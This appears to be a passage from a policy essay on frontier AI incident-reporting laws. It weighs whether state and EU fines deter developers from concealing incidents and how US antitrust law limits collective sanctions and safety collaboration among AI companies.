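The state fines are far too small to deter this developer, which earns a million dollars about every 13 minutes. The EU fine deters it if the chance of being caught and fined is above 28%.

The state fines are too small to deter even the smallest developers they cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose fines for unreported incidents only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A month's delay would cost a developer at that threshold about $4.2 million, more than either the $1 million or the $3 million fine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original $10 million fine would have deterred a developer with $500 million in revenue if the chance of being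 caught was above 42%, but not one with OpenAI's revenue.

The 28% threshold for the EU fine doesn't depend on the developer's revenue, because the fine and the value of the delay both grow in proportion to it. The threshold is higher for a fast-growing developer, though. If revenue has doubled since the previous financial year, the fine is half as large relative to current sales, and the threshold rises to 56%. The threshold also rises with the value of the delay. If a month's lead were worth 36% of a month's revenue, even a fine that was certain to be imposed would only just cancel the gain.

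Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden incident and a one-in-three chance of then proving that the law required a report. The expected value of an EU-sized fine is $200 million, and the developer is better off staying silent. If the law clearly defined which incidents must be reported, the expected fine would rise to $600 million, enough to make reporting the better choice. In this example, a clearer definition would deter silence as much as tripling the fine, without raising the amount an honest developer could lose to a false sanction. That potential loss sets the upper limit of the "fine window".

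SB 53 may also improve detection, because it bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on critical safety risks and who tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. But an employee has to know about an incident and be willing to risk their career to report it. Even with better detection, a $1 million fine is still far below $333 million.

### What a small fine can still do

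The publicity from a fine can matter more than the amount. In California the attorney general has to sue to collect a fine, so the case would name a developer whose incident reports would otherwise have stayed confidential. Customers, investors and other regulators would learn that it had concealed an accident. But if the chance of exposure were only 10%, the publicity would have to cost the developer more than $3 billion to outweigh the $333 million it gained by staying silent. Losing government contracts or facing emergency legislation might cost that much, but losing a few large customers would not.

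A legal duty can also change decisions inside a company. An employee who wants to report an incident can say that the law requires it, which is a stronger argument than saying it would be a good idea. Many companies obey rules without calculating their odds of being caught, partly because directors and lawyers don't want to approve a violation in writing. American drug companies posted more of their trial results on time than universities did, although the Food and Drug Administration had fined nobody.

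A small fine could reassure a reluctant cooperator because of this habit of obedience. Even if it knows the fine is trivial, it may expect a rival with a cautious legal department to comply. It would be less confident about a rival that treats fines as a business expense, and in Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment, a weak sanction made people more likely to think this way. A small fine could therefore reassure developers about one competitor and make them more suspicious of another.

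State agencies could strengthen the effect by publishing how many developers had filed reports. If five of the six largest had filed, each would have some reason to believe that reporting was normal. With so few companies, though, outsiders might be able to guess which one had not filed.

### When punishing together becomes a boycott

If governments punish silence only weakly, developers might want to punish it themselves, but US antitrust law limits how far they can go. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

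The law applies to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to stop sharing with a rival is usually safe. If five developers agree to cut off a sixth, they risk a group boycott claim. The risk would be greatest if they also agreed to stop selling the sixth developer things it needs to compete. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI companies, so a joint refusal by those three could put a developer out of business.

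A good reason for punishing a rival may not make the punishment legal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said their boycott would have been unlawful even if copying the designs had also been unlawful. In 1978 the Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

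A collective slowdown raises a similar problem. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that if developers agreed to pause work when a model failed a safety test, a court could see the pause as a restriction of output. The same legal risk affects the threat to race that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each firm could decide alone to speed up if its rival did, but a written agreement to stay slow until then might be illegal. Holland & Knight advise that a court would view companies that agreed to slow down together very differently from companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own timetables.

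Sharing safety findings is much easier to defend, because it does not have to limit what anyone sells. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty alone can discourage them. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in 2025 because they feared scrutiny. They may equally have wanted to protect their trade secrets. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their sharing agreement three months after US authorities withdrew guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so the lack of guidance did not stop them.

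The fear of a lawsuit is still realistic. xAI sued Apple and OpenAI under antitrust law in August 2025 over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. That dispute did not involve safety data, but a developer willing to sue over it would probably also sue if competitors excluded it from something valuable. Winning plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, so even a weak claim is worth taking seriously.

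### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal liability. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify which forms of safety coordination are lawful. Felstead's 2026 article sets out four ways to do this.

| Proposal | What it would protect | Main gap |
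|---|---|---|
| Expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research would get the rule of reason, and damages would not exceed actual losses | The act excludes agreements to restrict output unless Congress amends it |
| Extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to AI risks | Companies could exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law | It protects sharing and excludes boycotts |
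| Issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors | Developers would know how the authorities intended to judge safety work | Private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan | Developers would learn its view before they acted | It is slower and covers only that plan |

These proposals would mostly help reluctant cooperators that hold back for legal reasons. They would do little to make a developer share findings it wants to keep secret, and they wouldn't give its rivals a new way to punish it. The cybersecurity act's protection explicitly does not permit boycotting. A forum could therefore gain a secure right to share warnings and still face antitrust risk if its members jointly cut off a defector.

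A safe harbour could protect a cartel like the Sugar Institute. Felstead answers that Congress could protect only restrictions linked to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, and require them to be temporary, transparent and open to review. These conditions would limit abuse if reviewers could judge the danger independently, but reviewers who had to rely on the developers' own account might approve a delay that mainly protected profits.

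A safe harbour also has to last. The cybersecurity act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. A developer deciding whether to reveal a serious flaw would have reason to worry that its protection could disappear during the next budget dispute.

### Incumbents and newcomers

Sanctions designed by the leading developers could keep newcomers out, even if nobody intended this. Large companies can afford auditors, lawyers and teams that write up vulnerabilities. If a forum required the same of every member and expelled those that didn't comply, small developers that couldn't afford these things would lose access to its warnings. Incumbents might also prefer rules that their own products already satisfy.

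*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) is a clear precedent. A vice-president of a leading maker of boiler safety devices, who also sat on one of the society's committees, helped arrange an official letter implying that a competitor's new device was unsafe. His company's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device, and the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards body could cause similar damage by letting a developer's employees judge whether a rival had concealed a flaw.

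Defenders of sanctions can reply that a dangerous model is dangerous whatever the size of the company that made it. A newcomer may also gain more from a forum than it contributes, since incumbents have larger security teams and more findings to share. The state laws partly address the objection by exempting developers below $500 million in revenue from fines for unreported incidents. Smaller frontier developers still have to report, but the drawback is that one with a very capable model could fail to report an incident without being fined.

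The number of affected companies could grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the laws' computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. It adds that the laws cover developers based elsewhere if people in those states can use their models. Rules written for six American companies would then apply to many firms that had no part in writing them.

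A forum can answer much of the objection by adopting neutral procedures, such as publishing its membership criteria, scaling its paperwork to a company's size and letting people with no stake in any developer decide disputes. It could also send urgent warnings to non-members while reserving routine findings for contributors. Sharing the warnings would weaken the incentive to join but protect the users of excluded developers' models.

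### Sanctions that remain lawful

Antitrust law still leaves developers several ways to respond to defection.

| Sanction | Usual position in US law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One developer withholds its findings in return | Lawful if it decides alone | If several do so after a meeting, a court may infer an agreement |
| A contract provides for suspension or damages | Lawful if the terms serve the sharing arrangement | Courts may refuse to enforce damages set as a punishment |
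| A forum expels a member | Often lawful under neutral rules that serve the forum's purpose | Riskier if companies cannot compete without belonging |
| A developer reports a rival to an authority | Lawful even if it harms the rival | A baseless report made to obstruct the rival loses this protection |

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supplies retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete. A forum that includes most of the leading AI developers might find it harder to deny having such power or control. Giving an accused member notice, a hearing and an independent appeal would help show that the forum was enforcing its rules rather than removing a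 competitor.

The planned standards body for AI developers would have less protection from antitrust claims than its model, FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and courts have sometimes shielded conduct under such federal supervision from antitrust claims. The planned body would have no such supervisor, so ordinary antitrust law would apply when its members punished anyone.

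A contract can set damages for withholding safety data, but American courts generally enforce damages fixed in advance only if they are a reasonable estimate of the likely loss. If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, damages must be ten times its gain to deter it, and a court may reject so large a sum as a penalty. Suspending the developer's access to shared findings avoids this problem.

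A developer that reports a rival to an authority leaves the decision to someone who doesn't compete with that rival. The three state reporting systems accept reports from the public as well as from developers, and a developer that discovered an incident at a rival could probably use them. Officials must review what developers report, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public. A tip would also achieve little if the incident fell outside the law's narrow definition.

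A developer can also expose itself to a fine without making any agreement with competitors, because SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to send every serious jailbreak to the Forum's members within 14 days, the attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise. The fine would still be at most $1 million per violation. A developer that dropped the promise would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so its rivals would know they could no longer rely on it.
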